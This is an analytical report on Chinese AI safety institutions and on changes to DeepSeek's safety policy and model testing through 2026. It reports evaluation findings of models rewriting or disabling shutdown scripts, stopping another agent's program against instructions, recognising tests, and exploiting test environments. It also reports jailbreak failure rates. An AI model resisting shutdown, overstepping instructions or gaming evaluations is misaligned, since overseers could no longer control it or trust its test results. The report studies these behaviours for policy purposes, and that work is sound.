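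Journal and conference reviewers could also ask for the results of biology and hacking tests. When reviewers raised the subject of safety, DeepSeek's researchers added details to get the R1 paper published. But Nature published the paper in September, and R1's weights had been public since January, so a reviewer who found a serious danger could have delayed the article but not the model's release.

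## Which routes to Chinese developers run through Chinese institutions?

Chinese institutions can impose requirements on DeepSeek that foreign critics cannot, but the most powerful, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), has mainly used its power to control political content. The bodies most concerned with bioweapons and loss of control can only advise. Western researchers who want DeepSeek to test for those dangers probably have their best chance through the process of turning advice into technical standards, because foreign experts already work with some of the people who write those standards.

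| Route | Who runs it | What it can require of a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of public AI services | CAC | Answers that meet its content rules |
| AI Safety Governance Framework and related standards | TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, under the CAC's guidance | Nothing directly, though regulators can adopt the standards |
| Safety commitments of December 2024 | An industry alliance and the state institute CAICT | Whatever the company promised |
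| AI Safety Benchmark | CAICT | Nothing; companies sign up for tests |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | A coalition centred on Tsinghua University | Nothing |
| Frontier risk framework | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Nothing; developers can borrow from it |
| Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform | Concordia AI | Nothing; Concordia publishes what it finds |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Senior Chinese and Western scientists | Nothing |

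### A regulator that checks political answers

DeepSeek has to register with the CAC to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public. Jackson cites a Financial Times report that officials reviewed Chinese models by asking them about sensitive topics and President Xi Jinping. According to Sheehan and Singer, privacy, discrimination and jobs have played a smaller part in China's binding AI rules.

The rules have mostly covered online services inside China. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, a Bulgarian news report from December 2026, reports that Chinese companies regarded the weights they posted on international platforms as research tools. The CAC could therefore test DeepSeek's chatbot with questions about Tiananmen, while the weights, which are more useful to criminals, presumably went online with much less scrutiny.

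Chinese rules also don't require regular red-teaming. Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI governance institute at China University of Political Science and Law, has said that regulation of the most advanced models depends mainly on researchers behaving ethically and reporting to the government in time. ChinAI, an American newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, quotes her in its issue *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

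Newer rules have mostly dealt with other problems. One bans companies from offering minors a virtual partner or family member, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The article appeared in AI Safety in China, a newsletter by Concordia AI, the Beijing consultancy that DeepSeek hired in 2026. A revision of an existing law added a passage on AI, but Concordia found that it created no new duties for developers. China also introduced export controls on AI in October 2026, though Concordia concluded that they would not end open-weight releases.

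Some Chinese legal scholars want much stronger oversight of AI. According to AI Safety in China, Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences argues that the State Council, China's cabinet, should have explicit power to suspend the development or deployment of systems that threaten human survival. Two scholars at Tongji University proposed a permanent centre that would assess open-source models and categorise them by their abilities and how far they could spread. This would provide the outside check before release that Western critics of DeepSeek want. But it is unclear whether or when China will pass a general AI law, according to AI Safety in China.

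The CAC already puts questions to models before the public can use them, so a simpler option might be to add questions about toxins and computer viruses, which it could do without a new law. That would still miss a model that DeepSeek released only as weights.

### Weapons and loss of control in TC260's framework

TC260 has published its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The framework pairs each risk with technical countermeasures, and its scope has grown:

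| Version | What TC260 covered or added |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2024 | Risks from AI itself and from its uses, including frontier risks |
| 2.0, September 2025 | More detail on weapons and loss of control; risks of open models; effects on jobs |
| 3.0, September 2026 | Agents and robots; models that cheat on tests or refuse to shut down; five grades of risk |

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) came out four months before R1. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported at the time that the framework included frontier risks, its term for dangers such as weapons misuse and loss of control. So Chinese standards writers had noticed these dangers before Western criticism of R1.

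In version 2.0, TC260 advised developers to keep sensitive data about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons out of training. This advice suits open-weight models especially well, because teaching a model something it never learned is harder than training away its refusals. TC260 also recommended "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. For open models themselves, it recommended little more than better assessment of the flaws they pass on. Hong Yanqing, a professor at Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important changes because it brought existential risk into policy.

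Version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework came out on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 prepared it under the CAC's guidance with research institutes and companies. According to the Korean news site OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, 26 organisations took part. They discussed real cases of models that cheated on evaluations and refused shutdown commands. For AI agents, they recommended giving each one an identity and as few permissions as possible, requiring a person's approval for high-risk actions, and withdrawing an agent's credentials when it is retired.

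TC260 also listed threats to ideological security and other countries' export controls, which can cut off supplies, among the risks of AI. An American researcher could agree with the advice on shutdown and still find American policy listed as a danger in the same document.

Companies don't have to follow the AI Safety Governance Framework. In an interview excerpted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the Chinese law scholar Wen Yuheng called version 3.0 a benchmark that regulators may follow. But Chinese officials can turn such guidance into standards quickly. TC260 drafted a plan for standards four months after version 1.0, and some of them, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by autumn 2025. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC uses the annual updates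 to keep its influence without issuing more binding law.

In March 2026 TC260 set up a working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory. At its first meeting, Zhou called on the group to anticipate frontier risks and to explore whether countries could recognise each other's test results, AI Safety in China reported. The group is probably the most useful opening for outsiders, because Zhou's laboratory also co-wrote China's best-known framework for catastrophic AI risk. Less encouragingly, its priorities for 2026 included agent safety, guardrails and the grading of AI applications, but no tests for biological weapons or loss of control.

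China's leaders have started to use some of the same language. Premier Li Qiang said at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai that humanity should always control AI, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*. At the 2026 conference, Xi used the term "loss of control", his first known mention of that risk for AI specifically. Contributors to DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford publication, doubted that he meant what Western safety researchers mean by it. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reported that the Foreign Ministry cited version 3.0 in September 2026 when reporters asked about warnings from American AI researchers. Even if the phrase is vague, an engineer in Hangzhou can now quote Xi when asking for time to test whether a model resists shutdown.

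### Company promises and state tests

The December 2024 commitments came from the AI Industry Alliance, a consortium that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology guides. The ministry also oversees CAICT, the institute that announced the commitments. The organisers of the Seoul Commitments had approached Chinese companies earlier that year, with little success. Singer thinks the wording the two texts share shows that the Seoul Commitments directly inspired the Chinese ones.

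He suggests that the organisers left out red lines because the government wanted to show it was embracing AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies. Without red lines, DeepSeek could test a model, find a dangerous ability and still release it with "appropriate" safety measures. The Chinese text does require more for securing data and critical infrastructure.

The alliance cannot fine anyone, but its members' pledges sometimes become rules. Singer traces China's regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes to the members' work on a self-discipline pledge in 2019 and 2020. In February 2026, 13 companies signed further commitments on AI agents.

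CAICT also tests models that companies register and gives the companies certificates. It launched its benchmark in 2024 and publishes most results without naming the models, so a bad score does little harm to a company's reputation.

In 2025 CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated two high-risk, nine medium, three low and one controllable. AI Safety in China gives some of the detail:

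- Non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without any changes.
- The models rejected fewer than 40% of advanced prompt attacks.
- They resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite code for malicious purposes.

These numbers aren't comparable with Cisco's, but a Chinese state institute reached a similar conclusion about how easily such models' safeguards fail, and DeepSeek cannot dismiss its findings as American.

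CAICT's priorities otherwise differ from Western testers'. Working with Ant Group, it found sensitive content in 6% of R1's written reasoning and called this a new type of content risk, according to ChinAI. In its November 2025 report, CAICT gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it judged the harm very severe but unlikely soon. The report did not discuss biological or chemical weapons. CAICT also observed there that foreign tests concentrate on frontier risks, while Chinese tests concentrate on compliance with domestic law and values.

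Three months later CAICT added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to its benchmark. The tests it announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new list. Western researchers could usefully offer to help, since CAICT has already said it wants to measure these risks.

### The experts in between

The China AI Safety and Development Association launched in February 2025, alongside an AI summit in Paris. It describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that it mainly represents China abroad and does not test models itself. It is important because of its members, who include Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest honour); Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister;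 and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council. CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory, which do test models, are also members.

The association's exact relationship with the government is unclear. Singer and colleagues believe its leaders' claim to have official support, but suspect that Beijing mostly wanted a seat in international discussions. The association is a good way for Western scientists to meet people who advise the government, but it offers little help in getting anything tested.

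Concordia AI is more active. It runs the monitoring platform and the newsletter, writes an annual report on AI safety in China, advises developers and tests their models. According to the platform's report for early 2026, Chinese and foreign models' safeguards against misuse were improving, while safety against loss of control stagnated. The August update reported that several models had crossed a key risk threshold and that risk scores had risen severalfold, according to AI Safety in China. Unlike CAICT, Concordia reports on these dangers publicly and in English.

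Much of what English readers know about these institutions also comes from Concordia, which has an interest in showing that they matter, though its reporting is fairly sober. When Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led a report for the World Internet Conference in November 2025, Concordia noted in its newsletter that the official summaries of the main sessions barely mentioned AI.

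### How red lines reached DeepSeek

Red lines are an example of how an idea can pass along these routes. In March 2024, senior Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. They proposed red lines under which no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, or substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. Two months later, companies promised in Seoul to set red lines of their own. The Chinese commitments that December did not include them.

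Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia revived the scientists' slogan of red lines in their 2025 framework and turned it into something engineers could measure. They defined a red line as an outcome nobody should accept, and a yellow line as an early warning, meaning a concrete way a model could cause that outcome. The laboratory's researchers then tested models in seven areas, including hacking, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication.

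DeepSeek published its own policy on 3 December 2026, 33 months after the Beijing meeting. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and sorts unreleased models into three tiers, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). According to the Bulgarian report, the company said it based its red lines mainly on expert judgement and the emerging international discussion.

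It is harder to show that DeepSeek took the idea from Shanghai. 数码风物志 (2026), in *DeepSeek的AI安全红线政策，符合国内的监管要求吗？*, says that the policy drew on version 2.0 of the Shanghai–Concordia framework, but the article is a weak source because it carries a notice that AI generated it from public information. DeepSeek's policy calls the dangers it covers "systemic risk", a term the EU's AI Act also uses, so the company may have borrowed from the EU as well. DeepSeek had also hired Concordia for a risk assessment shortly before, which would have introduced its staff to the idea more directly than any conference.

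The sequence does fit a pattern Singer describes. Chinese officials often restate a foreign idea in a domestic document before they adopt it, because an idea needs Chinese roots to last. In 2023, China launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI safety. Hong, a Chinese expert quoted by China Daily (2025), similarly said that version 2.0 brought China closer to international norms. A Western researcher who wants an idea to reach DeepSeek may therefore have to accept that it will be presented as someone else's.

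### What Western researchers can do

Writing reports jointly with Chinese experts is the most established route. The CAC, which has more power over DeepSeek than any other regulator, organises the World Internet Conference. Through the conference's report, Ó hÉigeartaigh and about 40 Chinese and foreign experts could present the regulator with proposals for shared early warnings and for halting a dangerous model's deployment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia among its contributors. Such reports rarely change a company's work directly, but they give Chinese standards writers agreed wording to borrow.

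Shared tests would probably do more. DeepSeek's weights are public, so CAICT and an American or British institute could each run the same questions on the same model without asking the company, then compare results. Matching results would make it much harder for DeepSeek to blame foreign bias, and any differences would teach both sides something about their methods. The institutes could begin with hacking, which CAICT already tests, and leave bioweapons until they trust each other with the questions. Zhou Bowen's proposal for mutual recognition gives them an official reason to try.

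Most translation is from Chinese into English. ChinAI and Concordia's newsletter explain Chinese documents to English readers, as does an American nonprofit's China AI Bulletin, introduced in Safe AI Forum's *Welcome to the China AI Bulletin*. To reach Chinese developers, someone with a finding about DeepSeek needs a Chinese version, with the prompts and method attached, and a person in China willing to pass it on. Concordia could help, since People's Daily and the business magazine Caijing have both covered or cited its work. The translation would take a translator a few days.

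Visits matter because few people are involved. At Concordia's forum in Shanghai in July 2026, Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian AI pioneer, spoke alongside Zhou and Xue. That February, Concordia, Tsinghua, Carnegie and two Oxford groups had held a workshop on handling AI crises near the Munich Security Conference. Such unofficial talks between experts, known as Track II, can continue when governments are not speaking. But the same people tend to attend, and talking with Xue does not amount to talking with DeepSeek's engineers.

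The case for funding is harder to assess. Grants could pay for test equipment or more staff at a small organisation like Concordia, but a Chinese group that depends on American money would be easy to portray as an American project. Paying for the Western half of a joint study avoids most of that problem.

### Independence, secrecy and risk to partners

*How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), by the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, objects that the Communist Party's goals for AI constrain what Chinese companies and scientists can do, and that part of what the state calls safety is unsafe by the standards of freer societies. Version 3.0's section on ideological security supports this. A better method for training refusals can also make a model refuse to discuss Tiananmen, as Huawei's "safe" version of R1 shows.

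The first objection is right about the institutions' limits, but a critic doesn't always need an independent institution. A company might take the December 2024 commitments seriously because the industry ministry backs them. The second objection is harder to answer. Western researchers can reduce the problem by working on tests for specific dangers, such as whether a model will help make nerve agents, and by avoiding general methods of content control, but they can't remove it because they don't control how TC260 uses the results.

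Secrecy makes it hard to tell whether any of these routes works. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies and found published safety results for 3.6% of them, according to the Bulgarian report. South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* (2025) reported that DeepSeek had privately tested its models for these risks, and that Chinese companies did not announce such results. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether a Chinese official had quietly persuaded a developer to improve a model.

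This is a good reason to ask Chinese partners for small disclosures first. CAICT could publish scores for companies that consent, or at least say which dangers it tested for. Some Chinese developers have also begun to act publicly on safety. Alibaba and Tencent have released advanced models with reduced offensive hacking abilities, and Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in stages. Nobody has shown which pressure led to these decisions, though they came soon after Beijing began paying new attention to loss of control over AI.

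Western critics usually give too little weight to the risk to Chinese partners. Suppose a scientist in Shanghai helps an American institute find a flaw in a DeepSeek model, and a congressional committee cites the flaw in a demand for tighter chip controls. TC260 counts such controls as a safety risk, so by the official definition the scientist would have helped make AI in China less safe. People who leave a project because of this risk seldom say why, so the size of the problem is hard to measure.

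Western researchers can lower the risk by testing American models in the same study, letting the Chinese partner see the text before publication, and choosing subjects that Chinese officials have already endorsed. A joint study of models that resist shutdown would be much safer for a Chinese scientist than one on censorship, and after version 3.0 it would count as following official guidance.

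## How far had DeepSeek's safety practice changed by the end of 2026, and why?

By December 2026 DeepSeek had paid an outside firm to test one of its models for dangerous abilities, let the firm publish the results, and set out rules for when it would withhold a model's weights. It had done none of this a year earlier. Its newer models also behaved better than its older ones in safety tests, though a skilled attacker could still get past their refusals. Western criticism may have helped cause these changes, but their timing and wording fit several other explanations at least as well.

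### The starting point in 2025

In September 2025 the South China Morning Post reported, relying on one person familiar with the matter, that DeepSeek had privately tested its models for "frontier risks". Digitimes, a Taiwanese technology outlet, pointed out that nobody outside the company knew when DeepSeek had run the tests or what they covered. DeepSeek did not comment.

Experts cited by Digitimes thought Chinese companies kept such work quiet because Beijing was watching for threats from AI and bad news could damage market confidence. Sarah Sun, who runs a Singapore nonprofit called AI Governance Exchange, said OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, publish risk reports partly to support fundraising. DeepSeek was not raising money in 2025, so by her logic it had less reason to publish.

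When DeepSeek released V3.2 that December without any safety results, the American blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *DeepSeek v3.2 Is Okay And Cheap But Slow* that the paper did not have even one sentence saying that DeepSeek had tested the model's safety or thought testing unnecessary. The company had shown it could report safety tests when it did so for R1 in *Nature* three months earlier, after the reviewers raised the subject.

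Other Chinese developers published just as little. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* reports a SemiAnalysis count in which 3.6% of 857 models, or about 31, had published safety results. The count covers only published results, so it would leave out DeepSeek's private tests of 2025, if the *South China Morning Post*'s source was right about them.

### Fangcun AI's test of V4.1 Flash

Fangcun AI, whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of V4.1 Flash in October 2026. According to The Straits Times, DeepSeek gave it no money, free computing or special access, so it used the public API. Fangcun tested whether an AI agent built on the model would go beyond its instructions, evade human oversight or improperly influence people. These evaluations were mostly about control and provide little evidence of whether the model would help a criminal who asked, which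 is what Cisco had tested.

The shutdown result drew the most attention. In a typical shutdown test, an agent working on a computer learns that the computer is about to switch off. The agent has enough access to tamper with the shutdown program, and the testers count how often it does. V4.1 Flash disabled the shutdown software in 39% of the tests in which it received only a warning. When Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2%.

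That drop makes it less likely that the model resists shutdown because it "wants" to keep running. Instead, it seems to treat shutdown as an obstacle to finishing its work, and it mostly complies once told which matters more. Fangcun's researchers interpret it similarly, writing that "its drive to finish the job can still override caution". Dong Yinpeng, the company's chief scientist, told Global Times that reinforcement learning leads models to find strategies their developers did not expect. Finding such strategies counts as skill in a game with fixed rules, but on someone's computer it can mean breaking limits that a person set.

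An operator can apparently fix most of the problem with one sentence of instructions, but has to know to write it, and a 2% rate would still leave some shutdowns disabled. Clear instructions also failed in one long task, when the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory although Fangcun had told it not to interfere with that program.

Fangcun found V4.1 Flash better than earlier V4 models in several tests, including scenarios about blackmail and about access to potentially dangerous tools. Global Times added that it approached or matched leading closed models in several areas. The improvement is probably real, though Fangcun warned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. (Fangcun started testing on 4 October and DeepSeek released the model on the 17th, so the earliest runs were presumably of the older versions.)

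Fangcun has its own commercial interest, since it sees these problems as directions for new products. Its chief executive, Li Xiaojian, also argued that open-weight models give outsiders more to examine than closed ones. That is true in principle, but Fangcun ran its tests through an API, which a closed model would also have offered.

### Concordia AI's test of V4 Pro

DeepSeek itself commissioned the second assessment, which came out in late November. In Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), the consultancy tested the August version of DeepSeek's larger model and compared it with the April version, with two Chinese rivals (Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3) and with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It covered five areas:

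| Area | What Concordia found |
|---|---|
| Hacking | Can help users find and exploit flaws, but cannot carry out a complete attack on a live target alone |
| Biology | Beats human baselines on some benchmarks; may make it easier to troubleshoot laboratory work or interpret DNA and protein sequences |
| Chemistry | Knows a lot, but is not the strongest model tested on hazardous compounds or advanced reasoning |
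| Manipulation | Covert attempts are easier to spot than the April version's; avoids persuasion on harmful topics much more often than before, but clearly less often than the other models |
| Loss of control | Limited ability to copy or improve itself or to act covertly for long; rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them |

In all five areas, the model's dangerous abilities were below those of the best closed and best open-weight models. Concordia AI also found it substantially safer than the April version.

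The gains shrank under adaptive jailbreaks, in which the attacker adjusts the approach in response to the model's answers. Safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Guardrails restored between 18.2 and 47.3 points, with the largest recovery in biology, but in the area where they helped least, the model would still have lost at least 20 points.

Someone who downloads the weights gets none of this protection. This is the basis for Concordia's main advice, that a less capable model can still be riskier to deploy than a more capable one. Stan (2026) noted in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* that FAR.AI, an American group that DeepSeek did not pay, had already called V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle. So a Western critic and DeepSeek's own contractor agree about the model's main weakness.

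Two Chinese teams independently found the same kind of behaviour within about two months. Their rates, the 40% and Fangcun's 39%, come from different models and possibly from different ways of counting, so the near match does not confirm either figure.

### Payment, access and models that notice the test

DeepSeek paid for the Concordia assessment, but the two agreed the fee in advance and it did not depend on the results. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests itself, and DeepSeek could not review, change or veto the findings. These terms are good, but they don't remove every conflict of interest. Concordia makes its money advising developers and would presumably like DeepSeek to hire it again. DeepSeek also chose the tester, and could have judged its likely tone from its earlier reports. But a consultancy trying to please its client would be unlikely to have published the 40% figure.

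The timing is a bigger weakness than the payment. The report appeared about fifteen weeks after the August date in the model's name, too late to stop a dangerous model from spreading. Tencent did better that month by having the safety firms Alice and Fangcun test its Hy4 model before release, according to Stan.

Both groups did "black-box" testing, sending requests and reading the replies without looking inside the model. This is enough to count refusals, but it measures the worst a model could do less reliably, because a serious attacker with the weights can retrain it. Concordia's summary does not mention any attempt to do so.

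Black-box testing is also less reliable when a model detects that it is being tested. Concordia checked its test records for signs of this and found them often on two benchmarks, Agentic-Misalignment and Shutdown-Resistance. The 40% figure, the most quoted in the report, presumably depends on the shutdown benchmark, so it is one of the report's least certain results.

The 40% figure could be too low for real work if a model that recognizes a test behaves better than usual, or too high if it treats the scenario as a puzzle in which breaking the script is the clever answer. Concordia advises caution but does not estimate which is more likely.

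Its comparison of the August and April versions is more reliable than the absolute figures. The same firm tested both models in the same project, so a badly designed scenario would distort both results. But if the August version was better at detecting tests, some of its apparent improvement would not be real.

Concordia also found that the model sometimes tried to look up answers or exploit weaknesses in the testing environment instead of solving the problem. This probably did not distort the scores much, because Concordia found few exact shortcuts in its own tests. But Fangcun saw similar behavior in V4.1 Flash, and a bank would not want it in an agent with access to its payment system.

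### The policy of 3 December

About a week after Concordia's report, DeepSeek posted a 12-page summary of its policy on managing systemic risk in the transparency section of its website. In the opening, quoted by National Business Daily, DeepSeek cited as its reasons a leap in models' abilities and a growing body of research suggesting that the most advanced models might be able to cause systemic harm. The four areas of concern it listed were cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

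DeepSeek now decides separately whether to offer each model through its website and API and whether to publish its weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

For the weights, DeepSeek compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed ones. It does this separately in each of the four areas, because a model that is average overall could still be the best in the world at hacking. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) confirms that an overall benchmark ranking does not decide the level. There are three levels:

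| Level | The model's abilities in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | An analysis against the red lines, measures to reduce the risk, consideration of a phased release, and approval by an ethics committee |
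| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line, and the committee's approval |

According to the Chinese news site Phoenix Technology, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability if the remaining risk is unacceptable.

The tests measure what a model can do, what it tends to do, and how well the safety measures work. According to the Chinese business outlet Yicai, DeepSeek separates the first two because a model that can deceive people but doesn't tend to poses a different problem from one that also tends to. If DeepSeek may publish a model's weights, it must also test that model without the filters that protect its own service.

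Testing without filters is the part of the policy that would please Western critics most. Before 2026, they could reasonably suspect that DeepSeek had never measured how its models behave when other people run them on their own computers. DeepSeek will measure this if it follows its policy.

The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. Yicai Global reports that they come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and that DeepSeek may invite outside experts when necessary. According to ChinaTechNews, the people who evaluate a model must be organisationally independent of those who manage its release. Future model cards (the documents that accompany a model) must list the risks DeepSeek evaluated and explain why it published the model.

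### What DeepSeek left to its own judgement

DeepSeek's red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and have no numerical limits. If a model rewrote its shutdown script in 40% of cases, an outsider with a copy of the policy could not tell whether that crossed the line for loss of control, and two members of the committee might disagree about it.

Numerical thresholds would be imperfect, because nobody knows what rate of shutdown resistance in a test corresponds to a real danger, and a developer can train a model to pass a fixed threshold. But without them, critics lose the main advantage of having a promise, which was that they could show if DeepSeek had broken it.

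DeepSeek also does not commit to publishing its full analyses of the safety margin for its strongest models. The source for this is an unsigned ChinaTechNews trade article that wrongly places the company in Beijing, but Yicai Global also describes the records as internal. The model card may therefore give a conclusion and some reasons without the supporting evidence. TechNode fairly described the policy as a set of conditions for release, but for now only DeepSeek can check whether it has met them.

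The committee provides little outside oversight because its members are DeepSeek's own staff, including product and operations managers as well as the safety team, and the experts are optional. Yicai doubted whether any AI company would strictly enforce its own commitments when they conflict with its commercial interests. Bnews' *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI* reports that the company plans to review the policy at least once a year and update it when regulations change significantly. DeepSeek could also use these updates to loosen the rules.

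The levels are the most debatable part. Concordia found V4 Pro's dangerous abilities below those of the best open-weight models in every area, so the August version would have been L1 in each. DeepSeek could then have published the model's weights after the standard assessment, without a red-line analysis or the committee's approval. The model's 40% shutdown result would apparently not have changed its level, because the levels depend on abilities and rewriting a script is a tendency. The standard assessment might have caught this behavior, but DeepSeek's published levels do not show what result would fail a model.

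The comparison also shifts as companies release stronger models. Suppose Moonshot publishes the world's best open-weight hacking model. DeepSeek can then treat any model even slightly weaker at hacking as L1. If DeepSeek then publishes a stronger model after the extra checks, that model becomes the new reference, and the next company with a similar policy can release a slightly weaker one with little scrutiny. Each release would follow the rules while criminals gained access to increasingly capable hacking models.

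This design works well for deciding on one release at a time. If a stronger model is already free to download, a weaker one gives attackers little that they don't have, and holding it back would mostly deprive honest users. DeepSeek counts defenders among those users, because security teams can run an open model on their own computers and people can build new safety tools with it. But the design does not limit what developers as a group may eventually publish, and neither do the red lines unless DeepSeek applies them to models at L1.

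### Why did DeepSeek change?

The changes happened at different times, so they may have different causes. The models were already safer by August 2026, DeepSeek's outside test came out in November, and its policy came out in December. If critics prompted all three changes, it still needs explaining why the process took so long.

CAISI still reported R1-0528 easy to jailbreak eight months after Cisco's test, and Concordia found the April 2026 version of V4 Pro much less safe than the August version. If Western jailbreak tests were the main cause of the improvement, DeepSeek ignored them for more than a year and then responded within four months. This timing suggests that something else had changed, though a delayed response is possible because retraining takes time and the company had more money by 2026.

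The timing suggests that Chinese standards explain DeepSeek's policy better than they explain the improvement in its models. TC260 released version 3.0 of its framework, which warns about models that resist shutdown, on 14 September 2026. V4 Pro had improved a month earlier. The policy came eleven weeks after version 3.0, which is about enough time to write one. The report in *И в Китай* calls the policy a direct result of a change of attitude in China, which it attributes to models starting to write code and carry out complex tasks themselves, and to TC260's new framework. It offers no evidence for this from inside DeepSeek.

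Events at American companies were also part of the background to DeepSeek's policy. On 18 November OpenAI described how it had paused internal training to meet its safety standards. On 30 November Amodei proposed considering a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, according to Yicai. DeepSeek published its policy three days after Amodei's proposal, which was too little time to set up a committee and write 12 pages. These announcements therefore probably did not cause the policy, though they may have affected when DeepSeek published it. The July attack on Hugging Face by agents built with OpenAI's models came early enough to influence both the people training V4 Pro and those drafting the policy.

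DeepSeek may have taken its list of dangers from the EU, from Concordia, or from Concordia's reading of the EU's rules. DeepSeek uses the EU's term "systemic risk" and names almost the same four dangers as the EU's Code of Practice, which adds radiological and nuclear weapons to the chemical and biological ones. Concordia's five areas are DeepSeek's four with chemistry and biology separated, and its report also has "systemic risk" in the title. ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek's policy refers to the red lines in the framework by Concordia and Shanghai AI Laboratory.

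The ethics committee, one of the most visible parts of the policy, may owe more to Chinese regulation than to foreign criticism. China's trial rules on ethics review in science and technology, in force since December 2023, also require such committees to have at least seven members. DeepSeek may have extended a body that the rules already expected it to have.

DeepSeek's stated reasons, the leap in abilities and the growing research, are consistent with every explanation for the change, and companies rarely credit their critics. But these reasons make it a little more plausible that DeepSeek was thinking about its next model rather than the current one. The stricter levels apply only to models that match the best open or closed ones, which V4 Pro did not, so a company that expected to stay behind would have had little use for them. DeepSeek was reportedly training V5 by then, and may have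 expected it to reach L2 or L3 in at least one area.

### What other Chinese developers did

If criticism of DeepSeek in particular had caused the change, its less criticised rivals should have changed less, but Alibaba, Tencent and Z.ai had also made their releases more cautious, and Tencent had outsiders test Hy4. Moonshot seems to be the exception. Concordia used its Kimi K3 for comparison, but neither Stan nor the Bulgarian report credits Moonshot with a similar step.

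This suggests the developers were responding to something they had in common. All were building models that could act as agents, and all answer to the same government. They could also hire Chinese testers such as Fangcun and Concordia much more easily than they could invite an American group. But the comparison doesn't rule out Western influence, because Western testers also criticised some of these companies. Tencent's Hunyuan models, for example, did badly on the biology benchmark that Remler described, and CAISI had tested models from Z.ai and Moonshot.

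Western research also reached DeepSeek through its Chinese contractor, Concordia. Concordia used the Agentic-Misalignment benchmark, which Anthropic created, and shutdown tests that build on work by Palisade Research, an American nonprofit. When Concordia's Beijing office told DeepSeek that V4 Pro rewrote shutdown scripts, it was passing on a concern and a test format that came from the United States. This influence is hard to separate from Chinese influence, and DeepSeek's engineers may not have cared where the test came from.

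### European rules, money and Beijing

Of the Western governments that might care about catastrophic risk, the EU has the most legal power over DeepSeek. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models and reduce the risk, even if they publish the weights. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission's power to fine developers was due to begin in August 2026, four months before DeepSeek published its policy. Whether V4 Pro counts as such a model depends partly on how much computing power DeepSeek used to train it.

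Press accounts of the policy do not say that the European AI Office, which enforces these duties, has approached DeepSeek. No Chinese company was among the first signatories of the Code of Practice in August 2025. DeepSeek's closest link to the office is again Concordia, one of 20 organisations the office chose in 2026 for a workshop on what qualifications outside evaluators should have. DeepSeek may have hired Concordia partly because European officials would recognise the name, but nobody has said so.

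DeepSeek would probably have promised more documentation if it had written the policy mainly for EU regulators. ChinaTechNews notes that organisations under the AI Act may still have to test downloaded models themselves, because DeepSeek keeps its detailed safety analyses private. The policy seems intended more to prepare for EU questions than to answer them.

DeepSeek may also have changed its practice for commercial reasons. It began raising funds in 2026, and Sun cited fundraising as one reason American laboratories publish risk reports. Some of DeepSeek's investors also wanted more ways to charge users. The new policy allowed the company to keep the weights of its strongest model private and sell access through its API without competition from other hosts, which would make the policy easier to get past a board.

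The policy would do much less for DeepSeek's business in America, where officials have restricted its products mainly because it is Chinese.

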